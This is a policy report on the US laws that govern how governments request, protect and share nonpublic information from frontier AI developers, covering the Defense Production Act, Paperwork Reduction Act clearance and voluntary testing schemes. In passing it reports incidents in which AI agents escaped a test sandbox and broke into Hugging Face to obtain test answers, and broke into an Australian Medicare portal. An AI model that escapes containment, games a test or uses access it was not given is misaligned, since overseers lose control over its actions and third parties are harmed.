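# Legal constraints on governments gathering nonpublic information from AI developers

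## What governments want to know and which laws apply

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. In the United States the leading ones are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each holds nonpublic information about its models, including test results, accidents, security measures and plans for the next model. Governments want some of this information because a model that writes good software may also help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. Mostly older laws govern how officials may request, store and share it. Congress wrote most of these laws for other purposes, such as supporting defense production, reducing government paperwork and giving the public access to federal records.

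AI companies know far more about their models than government officials do. For that reason, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), two of whom worked at Google DeepMind, argued that developers should report safety-critical information to governments. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers add that assessing risk requires both sides, because the companies understand the models while the government has classified knowledge of weapons and the duty to protect the public. They also explain that timing matters because many of the best responses to a dangerous model lie outside AI, such as hardening power grids or expanding biodefense, and take time to build.

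### Six kinds of information

Dangerous-capability test results show whether a model can help a user do things like make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Officials want these results early, partly to have more time to respond and partly because they help forecast what other models will be able to do. Egan and colleagues observe that once a frontier model shows a capability, cheaper and foreign models reliably show it soon afterwards, including models that anyone can download. The scores are only mildly sensitive. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers already publish results on some standard tests with their major releases.

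Incidents are events in which a model or its safeguards fail. The best-known began as an OpenAI test of hacking ability in July 2026. Software agents built on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what officials would still need to ask after OpenAI's public summary: how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long detection took, and whether similar events had happened before. The answers to such questions are in records such as the activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools listed in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). A short summary of an incident reveals few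 trade secrets and the logs can reveal many more, but even a summary may harm the company's reputation or lead to a lawsuit.

Governments would also want to know how well developers protect their model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and no government can take it back afterwards, so officials would want to learn of weak defenses before a thief does. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report model theft even if it has not yet harmed anyone. Unusually for sensitive information, a description of the defenses would help thieves a lot but competitors little. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern about describing the safeguards on models that developers use internally, and add that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developer did not intend, might also exploit the description.

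Officials can use a company's training plans and computing power to judge what it may be able to build next. Models trained with more computing power have tended to be more capable and to pose more risk. Charnock and colleagues note that such figures could also show competitors a company's research strategy, or reveal a new training run long before release, and that news of a large shift of chips toward internal work could push rivals to speed up. They suggest giving the public rough or normalized figures and giving regulators the detail.

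Officials would also want to know which tasks models perform when a company uses them internally for AI research, how long they run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A compromised or misaligned model in that position could distort safety research, plant exploitable code or poison its successor's training data. Arnold and Llerena expect internal models to be more capable than public ones most of the time, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards, so a government that monitors only public releases would usually miss the most capable models. Companies have a moderate commercial objection to reporting this information, since task lists expose proprietary workflows. Charnock and colleagues concede that no form of private reporting removes the risk that a regulator will dislike what it reads.

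Algorithmic methods, the techniques that get more capability out of the same chips, are the hardest information for governments to obtain. A better method can put a dangerous model within reach of a smaller company. It can also let that model fall below a legal threshold based on computing power, such as California's. But a method loses much of its commercial value once a rival learns it, and companies resist disclosing much less sensitive information. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) describes xAI's challenge to a California law that requires only high-level public information about training data. Officials probably seldom need the method itself, since an estimate of how much computing power it saves would answer most of their questions.

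### Why published documents leave gaps

Developers publish information about their models, but it can appear weeks after they start using a model internally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, which runs to more than 240 pages, appeared on April 7, 2026, six weeks after Anthropic opened an early version to its own staff on February 24. By the time the card appeared, the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers during tests, without human help. Government organizations were among the outside testers, so some officials knew before the public did, but only because Anthropic gave them access.

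Other companies have published late or only in part. Google promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report its systems' capabilities publicly. According to Egan and colleagues, Google published a brief document on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after launch and a fuller safety evaluation more than a month after. Even a legal duty to publish leaves some information secret. Lawfare examined four bills that would make developers publish their safety plans and found that all four let companies redact sensitive material.

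A case from Australia shows where the time goes. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament:

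| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | up to 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for tips from the public | at least 29 |
| About September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials have the news | 9 |

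A duty to report could have shortened the 29 days. OpenAI admitted that it should have notified the government more promptly (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Such a duty could have shortened the 54 days only if the law also required the company to look for such events, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The government was responsible for the last nine days.

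Unnoticed incidents seem to be common. SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* (2026) describes how Anthropic found three containment failures of its own only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), incidents involving the US education and commerce departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission happened without OpenAI's knowledge. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behavior, many of them not yet public. That figure comes from unnamed sources and includes tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the episodes had caused no known harm outside the companies, so an agency that received all of them would need a way to find the few that matter.

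### The path of a piece of information

Suppose a federal official wants one of these facts. It has up to six steps to pass through, and different law applies at each.

1. Power to ask. Any agency may invite a company to talk, but compelling an answer takes a statute, and the nearest one to hand is section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defense. As LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the DPA to make developers of powerful models report to the Commerce Department. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025.

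2. Clearance of the request. The Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA) requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office, OMB, before it puts the same questions to ten or more persons. The part of OMB that reviews the questions is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). The Constitution sets outer limits on what any demand may contain.

3. Receipt. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose business secrets without legal authorization. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, which describes much of what a frontier developer knows.

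4. Protection from release. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone a right to federal agency records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Requesters are already at work on AI. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the Commerce Department for the text of the voluntary review scheme under Executive Order 14409, signed that June, and for the names of the companies in it.

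5. Sharing. Several laws overlap here, chief among them the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which protects companies that share cyber threat data and which people often confuse with the agency called CISA. Antitrust law limits what rival developers may tell one another, even with an official in the room. Some state laws restrict what a state may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal models. Arnold and Llerena object that these are perhaps the documents likeliest to bear on national security.

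6. Classification. A presidential order, Executive Order 13526 of 2009, sets the general rules for restricting information to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. The capability threshold that triggers review under Executive Order 14409 is itself classified. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes a public screening measure alongside it, so that developers can tell whether the government is reviewing them.

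Governments get plenty of information without compelling anyone to provide it. A developer may voluntarily give a test result to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. The result can still become a federal record, so questions of secrecy, release, sharing and classification still apply. Even an open call for comments raises them. A White House notice on AI in the Federal Register (2025) stated that replies would be subject to FOIA.

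### Three problems that people confuse

Complaints that "the law" keeps governments uninformed about AI combine three different problems, and solving one may do nothing to solve the others.

A law may forbid or slow the request. The PRA is the clearest example. An official who has the authority, the questions and a willing company can still have to wait for OIRA's review. Mechanick (2025), who used to work in OIRA's front office, argues in *How to fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* that the statute undermines its own purposes and that reform would cut the delays substantially. An exemption or a faster review solves this problem.

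Sometimes no law compels an answer, as the Hugging Face breach shows. California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically, with four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the breach arguably met no category, and that a mandatory report would in any case have contained little more than a date and a brief summary. Getting more information about the breach would have required a broader duty to report or a power to investigate, and abolishing the PRA would have provided neither.

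The remaining problem is that companies fear what will happen after they answer. Egan and colleagues cite a report that lawyers advised one frontier developer against working with the government on assessments of chemical, biological, nuclear and similar risks, because cooperation might expose it to liability and regulation. Nothing barred the government from asking, and the company may well have been willing to cooperate. Disclosure can also bring public criticism. Anthropic was criticized in 2025 for disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompted to take initiative, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or the press. Later tests found the same tendency in other companies' models, whose developers had not disclosed it. Unlike a subpoena, confidentiality rules and liability protection address this fear. A company that answers under threat, with no assurance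 about where the answer will go, has a strong incentive to answer narrowly.

Of the three, the lack of a duty to answer explains most of the public cases from 2026. In the accounts of the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, no agency was waiting for permission to send a question, because officials did not yet know there was anything to ask about. This evidence is skewed, however, since the news covers breaches but not the questionnaires that agencies drop because clearance would take too long.

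## Choosing between a voluntary agreement and a legal demand

A federal official who wants information from a frontier developer can ask for it or demand it. Asking is usually quicker and can get the government a model to test, but the company decides what to hand over. If a statute supports it, a demand can reach records that a company would rather not share, such as training plans and reports of failures. As of December 2026, the federal government mostly asks. Its broadest power to demand information, section 705 of the DPA, expires on December 11 unless Congress extends it.

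### What developers provide voluntarily

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after public release. In May 2026 CAISI renegotiated those agreements and signed others with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

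Government testers with access to a model are well placed to learn what it can do. They can run their own experiments, including some that draw on classified knowledge, and may find a capability that the company missed. But testing a finished model reveals little about who could steal its weights, what went wrong during its training or what the company plans to train next. Officials still depend on the company's staff to volunteer that information.

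President Trump created another voluntary scheme on June 2, 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 of the order concerns hacking ability, and works like this:

1. The Treasury, the Department of War (the Pentagon) and the Department of Homeland Security develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities.
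2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

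Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers two days is still within the order. The period is also counted back from release to outsiders, regardless of when internal use began. If the scheme had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, with April 7 as the planned release date, a full 30 days of government access would have begun on March 8, twelve days after Anthropic's staff first had the model. The threshold measures only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

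The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The framework has to supply the details, but the administration has not published it, and its secrecy is now the subject of a lawsuit. The requirements on use may matter most to a developer, which will want to know whether officials can rely on a test result to restrict its product. The order gives developers no rights they could enforce in court, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on its agreement with the government or on general laws such as the Trade Secrets Act.

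Section 3 also bars officials from reading it as authorizing any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This bar does not affect the government's powers under other laws, and it does not mention reporting. The Commerce Department could therefore use the DPA to require developers to report their test results without contradicting the order.

The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and safety tests. The answers would help officials, since the order promises them only access to the model. But a company can decline to answer, and a developer with something alarming to report has the most reason to decline.

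### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Section 705 lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The President can also require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Each step must be "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the DPA, and Congress specified that this includes studying whether American industry can support the national defense. Presidents have delegated the power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long used it to survey industries that matter to the military.

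Before sending a demand, officials must define its purpose and check that no other agency already has adequate data. For AI, this means asking CAISI what data it has. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would raise the maximum fine to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Either fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the threat of a court order, and of prosecution for the individuals who refuse, is probably a stronger incentive to comply.

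Section 705(d) forbids officials to publish or disclose information obtained under section 705 that the government has deemed confidential, unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. Officials who break this rule face a fine. A company that volunteers the same information has to rely on its agreement and on more general laws, so a developer that is willing to talk but worried about leaks might reasonably prefer to receive a demand.

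The section 705 power lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. Congress gave most of the DPA an expiry date from the start and has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions that never expire, and section 705 is not among them. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then revived it until January 30, 2026, and later extended it to September 30 in the annual defense authorization act, according to the 2026 update of the same report. The latest extension, in a stopgap spending law, moves the date to December 11, 2026, according to the text the Senate Appropriations Committee released as *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The House cleared the law on September 1 and the President signed it the next day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production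 Starts* (2026).

Section 705 is therefore in force on December 5, 2026, with six days left. If BIS sent a questionnaire today with a 30-day deadline, answers would be due on January 4, after the Act expires, and a reluctant company would have an argument for not replying. H.R. 7688 would extend the Act to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Hill, 2026) proposed the same extension in June as an addition to another bill. The vote suggests that Congress will eventually renew the Act, but the short extensions are still a problem for anyone who wants to build a permanent reporting system on it.

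### The 2024 survey and the proposed reporting rule

The government has used section 705 to collect safety information from frontier developers once. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, applied to companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The companies had to report their training activities, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

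BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order. On September 11, 2024 it proposed to replace the one-time survey with a permanent duty to report every quarter, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The main terms were:

| Element | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Any training run of more than 10^26 computational operations |
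| Computing clusters covered | Networking above 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second |
| Notification | Every quarter, covering plans for the next six months |
| Time to answer BIS's questions | 30 days |
| Time to correct an incomplete answer | 14 days |
| Time to answer follow-up questions | 7 days |
| Companies expected to report | Between 0 and 15 |
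| Expected work | 5,000 hours a year for all companies together |

With 15 companies, 5,000 hours a year is about 333 hours each, or two months of work for one employee. That is a small burden relative to the information the government would have received. BIS could ask about security measures, test results and anything else relevant to safety or national security. It also planned to ask the questions under a Paperwork Reduction Act approval it already held.

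The rule's main weakness was its slow reporting schedule. If a company had decided on April 16, the day after a filing date, to start a large training run, it would not have had to notify BIS until July 15. Even if BIS had sent its questions that same day, the answers would not have been due until August 14, 120 days after the decision. The rule also had no separate deadline for reporting accidents, so a company whose software agents escaped from a test in late July would next have filed on October 15. Officials can learn from quarterly reports which companies are building what, but the reports are poorly suited to alerting them to urgent problems.

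The threshold could also have missed dangerous models. BIS noted that it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" in 2024, and expected to update it. But the proposal had no separate test of a model's capabilities. A developer whose training run stayed below 10^26 operations could have found a dangerous capability without having to report anything to BIS, unless it also had a large enough computing cluster.

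President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, before BIS had made the rule final. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the information but not the power to collect it, because BIS had relied on section 705 and on a 2012 delegation, Executive Order 13603, neither of which depends on the Biden order. BIS has not given up surveys. In November 2026 Newsroom America carried a Department of War announcement that the department and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturers about obstacles to additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. BIS could send frontier developers a questionnaire too, but the administration does not want one.

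### Whether the Act reaches safety information

Critics argued that the 2023 order was unlawful because the DPA is about producing things. Mehra (2025) makes this argument most fully in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a George Mason University research center that generally favors free markets. Mehra accepts that section 705 is broad but argues that it covers only information needed to administer the DPA, which exists to make sure that critical goods and services are available for national defense. Presidents have used the DPA for weapons, minerals, pipelines and vaccines. In Mehra's view, AI was not in short supply, and the order collected "abstract knowledge" that would mostly help the government write future regulations.

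Mehra adds that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress gave an agency a power of great economic or political significance unless the law clearly says so. To be upheld, a new order would need a concrete connection to defense capabilities, specific threats and measures tied to tangible defense needs.

BIS had tried to supply that connection in its proposed rule. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers, surveillance equipment and security software were already putting AI into their products, so the government needed to know:

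- how many American companies could build advanced models, in order to judge whether the defense industry would have enough of them;
- how those companies tested their models, because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people;
- how well they protected their models, because an enemy could disable or manipulate them;
- what dangerous capabilities they had found, because enemies might use the same capabilities against the United States.

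BIS has the stronger argument on the first three. Officials can't judge whether the defense industry has enough secure and reliable models without asking the companies that make them, and Congress did not make industry studies conditional on a shortage. BIS's surveys routinely cover research, technology and competitive outlook. Much of Mehra's case rests on other aims of the order, such as preventing discrimination and labeling AI-generated content, which have little to do with the information BIS set out to collect. Mehra also concedes a large part of what BIS wanted by accepting that courts would probably defer to an order making AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries.

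The fourth reason is weaker because a test showing that a model can help someone make a pathogen concerns public health more than the supply of military equipment. BIS would have to rely on the DPA's definition of national defense, which includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. H.R. 7688 would strengthen BIS's case by adding preparedness for public health emergencies to that definition. A demand for test results on hacking is easier to defend, since a model that can break into power grids plainly threatens critical infrastructure.

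Permanent reporting is harder to justify than a single survey. LawAI finds the main public arguments against the order legally dubious, but notes that earlier surveys were one-time assessments of an industry and that BIS had last assessed the AI sector in 1994. When Congress renewed the DPA in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected to collecting industrial data from companies in peacetime. His objection has no legal force, but it shows that doubts about this power predate the order.

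The major questions argument looks weak against a duty this small. Even at an assumed $300 an hour, 5,000 hours of work a year would cost the whole industry $1.5 million. No court ruled on these issues before President Trump revoked the order. If officials use section 705 again, the safest course is probably a one-time survey that explains how each question relates to defense, with another survey when the technology has changed.

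### Other ways to compel an answer

Export controls are rules on sending sensitive goods, software and knowledge abroad, and BIS administers the ones that cover products with both civilian and military uses. They can produce information as a by-product, because a company that needs a license has to describe what it wants to export and who will receive it. LawAI explains that "export" has a broad legal meaning, which can include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. BIS can also notify a single company in writing that a particular activity requires a license. Export controls generally do not cover software that its developer has published without restrictions, so they provide little information about open models. They are also poorly suited to officials who only want information, because they are designed to stop transactions and a company that never needs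 a license does not have to file an application.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, may be more useful for gathering this information than its name suggests. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file special reports about their business, even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, how they tested their companion chatbots for harm to children. It can also issue civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas, when it investigates unfair or deceptive conduct. A developer that advertises strong safeguards when its test results show they are weak is an obvious target. The FTC knows more about advertising and privacy than about pathogens or network intrusion, so it would need help from CAISI or the intelligence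 agencies to judge the answers.

Federal agencies also buy AI, and their contracts can require test results, prompt notice of accidents and access for inspectors without a new law. On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. It also requires the systems they adopt to be reliable and controllable. Officials can hardly check that without evidence from the developer, so the memorandum gives them a reason to ask for it and more purchases to which they can attach conditions. But a contract binds only companies that want the business, and it may cover only the version sold to the government, not the more capable one that the developer uses internally.

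Congress can ask about almost anything on which it might legislate, and it usually begins with a letter. In July 2024 five senators asked OpenAI whether it would let government agencies test its next major model before release. The company signed its agreement with the US AI Safety Institute the following month, though the letter may have had nothing to do with it. If a company does not cooperate, a committee can issue a subpoena, but enforcing one against a company determined to resist can take months or years. Companies have a particular reason to be wary of Congress because, although FOIA does not apply to it, the Trade Secrets Act does not restrain its members, and a committee can decide for itself to publish what it receives.

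| Route | Best for learning | If the company refuses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreement | What a model can do | No penalty | The company can decline |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability shortly before release | No penalty | Cyber only; up to 30 days |
| DPA section 705 | Plans, security, test results | Court order, fine or prison | Expires December 11, 2026; needs a link to defense |
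| Export controls | Foreign users and transfers | No license, or penalties | Built to restrict, not to inform |
| FTC orders | Safety claims and harm to consumers | Court order and fines | Little expertise in weapons or hacking |
| Government contract | Whatever the contract specifies | Loss of the contract | Covers only suppliers |
| Congressional subpoena | Anything relevant to legislation | Contempt proceedings | Slow to enforce; weak secrecy |

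An official who wants to know whether a model can write a working cyberattack should ask the developer for voluntary access, because a test by government experts is more informative than a company's description. Officials should consider a legal demand to find out how many near-accidents a developer had last year, because the company knows the number, has an interest in keeping it quiet, and could withhold it under a voluntary scheme. The government can also use both, since a signed agreement does not take away its power to send a demand later, although a company that receives one after cooperating may cooperate less the next time.

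### How voluntary cooperation is

In June 2026, the same month as Executive Order 14409, the government issued an export-control order against Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the administration required the company to suspend access to a frontier model that showed advanced cyber capabilities. CRS suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect industry's compliance with the voluntary scheme.

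The episode shows that the order's bar on licensing gives a developer little protection. Section 3 does not authorize preclearance, but the government can still restrict a model under export law after learning what the model can do. The testers at CAISI and the export-control officials at BIS also answer to the same Secretary of Commerce. A developer deciding whether to share an alarming test result has to consider that the government may use the result as grounds to restrict the developer's product.

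Under this pressure, a company may join a voluntary scheme because it expects harsher treatment if it stays out, which makes its cooperation only partly voluntary. It may also join and reveal as little as possible. More companies could then take part while the government learns less from each, so a long list of signatories is poor evidence that officials are well informed. A better test will be whether, after the June order, developers offer models for review early, with safeguards removed and their own worrying results included. Fear of that order can't explain the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which came before it.

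The government could reduce the conflict by promising not to penalize a company solely because of a result it volunteers, while keeping the right to restrict a dangerous model. A promise never to restrict the model would be irresponsible, and few companies would believe it. Officials could also tell companies in advance which findings would lead to restrictions, as far as secrecy allows, so that companies could better predict the consequences of disclosure.

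A new body may soon have to choose between voluntary agreements and legal demands. On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the FTC lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its announced work is largely consultation. Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

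A presidential announcement can't give a task force the power to issue subpoenas, so the Super Intelligence Force will have to rely on other agencies' powers. Its leaders are well placed to do so. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which decides what counts as a covered frontier model. The FTC can order companies to file reports, and that power, unlike the DPA, does not expire on December 11. If Congress lets the DPA lapse again, the FTC may be the task force's quickest route to a developer's records.

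## Getting a questionnaire approved under the Paperwork Reduction Act

Even an official with the power to demand answers may first need OMB to approve the questions under the PRA, which Congress passed in 1980 and rewrote in 1995 because agencies were making people fill in too many forms. OMB put the total paperwork burden at 10.34 billion hours in fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024). The 5,000 hours a year that BIS expected its AI reporting rule to take would have been about one two-millionth of that. But the Act has no general exemption for small burdens, so a short questionnaire for a few rich companies can face the same process as a form for millions of taxpayers.

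### Which requests need approval

The statute is in sections 3501 to 3521 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Public Printing and Documents*. Most of the working detail is in OMB's regulation, 5 CFR part 1320 (eCFR, *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public*, 1995). The threshold of ten persons applies to identical questions and to requirements to keep, report or publish the same records. A company counts as a person. The format doesn't matter, so an official who reads the same questions to ten companies over the phone needs approval. The agency still needs approval if it hires a contractor to make the calls, because it is sponsoring the collection.

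The Act covers voluntary questions because it is meant to limit the time people spend answering the government, and an optional question can take as long to answer as a compulsory one. Mechanick adds that many people believe voluntary requests are mandatory. A developer that has watched the government restrict a competitor's model might well assume that a voluntary request from the Commerce Department is mandatory.

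OMB counts everyone an agency asks within any 12-month period, so an agency that asks five companies in January and five more in June has reached ten. OMB also counts a company's separately incorporated subsidiaries and affiliates if the company is likely to forward the questions to them, but not employees or contractors who help with the answers. An agency that asks eight developers therefore reaches ten if two of them are each likely to forward the questions to a subsidiary.

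OMB presumes that questions addressed to "all or a substantial majority of an industry" involve at least ten persons, even if the industry has only eight members. An agency could try to rebut the presumption by listing the eight. It could point out that the regulation uses "presumed" here but "deemed" for requirements in a general rule, and that the statute contains no such presumption. The agency could also argue that the industry is AI as a whole, of which eight companies are a tiny part. But OMB decides what falls under the Act, so the agency would have to persuade the office whose review it hopes to avoid.

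### Clearance in order

1. Draft. Staff write the questions and a plan for using the answers. A separate office in the agency reviews them and must produce a "specific, objectively supported" estimate of the burden, including the time companies spend searching for records.

2. First notice. The agency describes the questionnaire in the Federal Register and takes public comments for 60 days.

3. Second notice. The agency revises the questions, certifies that they are necessary and do not duplicate information it could reasonably get elsewhere, and sends them to OIRA. It publishes another notice, and the public has 30 more days to comment.

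4. OIRA review. OIRA must wait for those 30 days to pass and should decide within 60 days of receiving the request or of the second notice, whichever is later. It can approve the questions, require changes or refuse.

5. Control number. OIRA assigns a number, which the agency must display on the questionnaire along with a statement that nobody has to answer without one. Approval lasts at most three years.

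6. Renewal. The agency repeats the public comment and applies at least 60 days before the approval expires. It can continue collecting answers while it waits. It needs OIRA's approval for any substantive change to the questions, which is awkward in a field where a good question can be out of date within a year.

If OIRA misses its deadline, the agency can obtain a control number valid for up to a year. But the Niskanen Center, the think tank that published Mechanick's study, explains in a footnote that OIRA can in practice keep reviewing because no court will enforce the deadline. Usually a single OIRA official handles a request. If the request may conflict with the administration's priorities, that official is likely to refer it to a political appointee, who may consult other White House offices. The official would almost certainly refer a questionnaire about frontier AI, so its approval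 would also depend on whether the White House wants the information.

OMB will not approve a questionnaire that requires written answers in under 30 days, or reports more than once a quarter, unless the agency shows a statutory requirement or another substantial need. BIS's 2024 proposal, with its quarterly reports and 30-day deadline, was at both limits. A rule that made developers report accidents within three days would need that justification. The agency must also show that it has procedures to protect trade secrets, and it can promise confidentiality only if a statute or regulation supports it.

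### What happens if an agency skips clearance

If a questionnaire lacks a valid control number, the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring it. Section 3512 of the U.S. Code makes the missing number a complete defense, which a company can raise at any time, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A developer could therefore ignore a DPA questionnaire that lacked a required number without facing the DPA's fines or prison terms. The defense does not cover duties that Congress itself imposes by statute, such as filing a tax return.

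For a voluntary questionnaire this protection adds little, because the company could refuse anyway. Sending the questionnaire without approval is still a violation, and OMB reports violations to Congress every year. Agency lawyers tend to be more cautious than the law requires. Mechanick observes that officials may get into serious trouble for skipping a required approval but almost never for seeking an unnecessary one. In 2016 OMB told agencies that they generally did not need approval to watch people try out a website or form, but some agencies' PRA officials continued to insist on it for years.

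### Eight developers and twenty questions

Suppose that on Monday, December 7, 2026, an agency finishes drafting twenty questions about how developers use their models internally. It wants the same answers from eight frontier developers, which make up nearly the whole industry, so OMB applies its presumption. The Federal Register takes three business days to publish each notice, the agency spends two weeks on the comments, and OIRA takes all the time it is allowed.

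| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 10, 2026 | First notice appears |
| February 8, 2027 | The 60-day comment period ends |
| February 22 | The agency sends the questions to OIRA |
| February 25 | Second notice appears |
| March 27 | The 30-day comment period ends |
| April 26 | OIRA's deadline |
| April 27 | The questionnaire goes out |
| May 27 | Answers are due |

On this timeline, an agency would wait 171 days between finishing its draft and receiving answers. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after putting the model into internal use. If a developer put a model into internal use on December 7 and published its card after the same interval, the card would appear on January 18, more than four months before answers to the agency's questionnaire were due.

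Each quicker route has a cost:

| Route | First answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency clearance | January 13, 2027 | Expires by June 5 and invites a lawsuit |
| Existing generic clearance | January 20, 2027 | The questions must fit an approved plan |
| Individual conversations | Mid-December 2026 | Answers are hard to compare |
| Open request for comments | January 9, 2027 | Companies choose what to reveal |
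| Investigation of one company | Varies | Yields nothing about the other seven |

#### Emergency clearance

An agency head can ask OMB to waive both comment periods if the information is essential to the agency's mission and the agency needs it before normal clearance would finish. The agency must also show that waiting would probably cause public harm, that something unanticipated has happened, or that the normal process would probably disrupt the collection or make the agency miss a legal deadline. OMB then decides within the time the agency requests. The table's figure of four days for this decision is an assumption.

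Emergency approval lasts at most 180 days from the date OMB receives the request, so in this example it would expire no later than June 5, 2027. OMB's regulation still gives the limit as 90 days, although Congress doubled it in 1996. To keep asking its questions after June 5, the agency would have to start normal clearance almost immediately.

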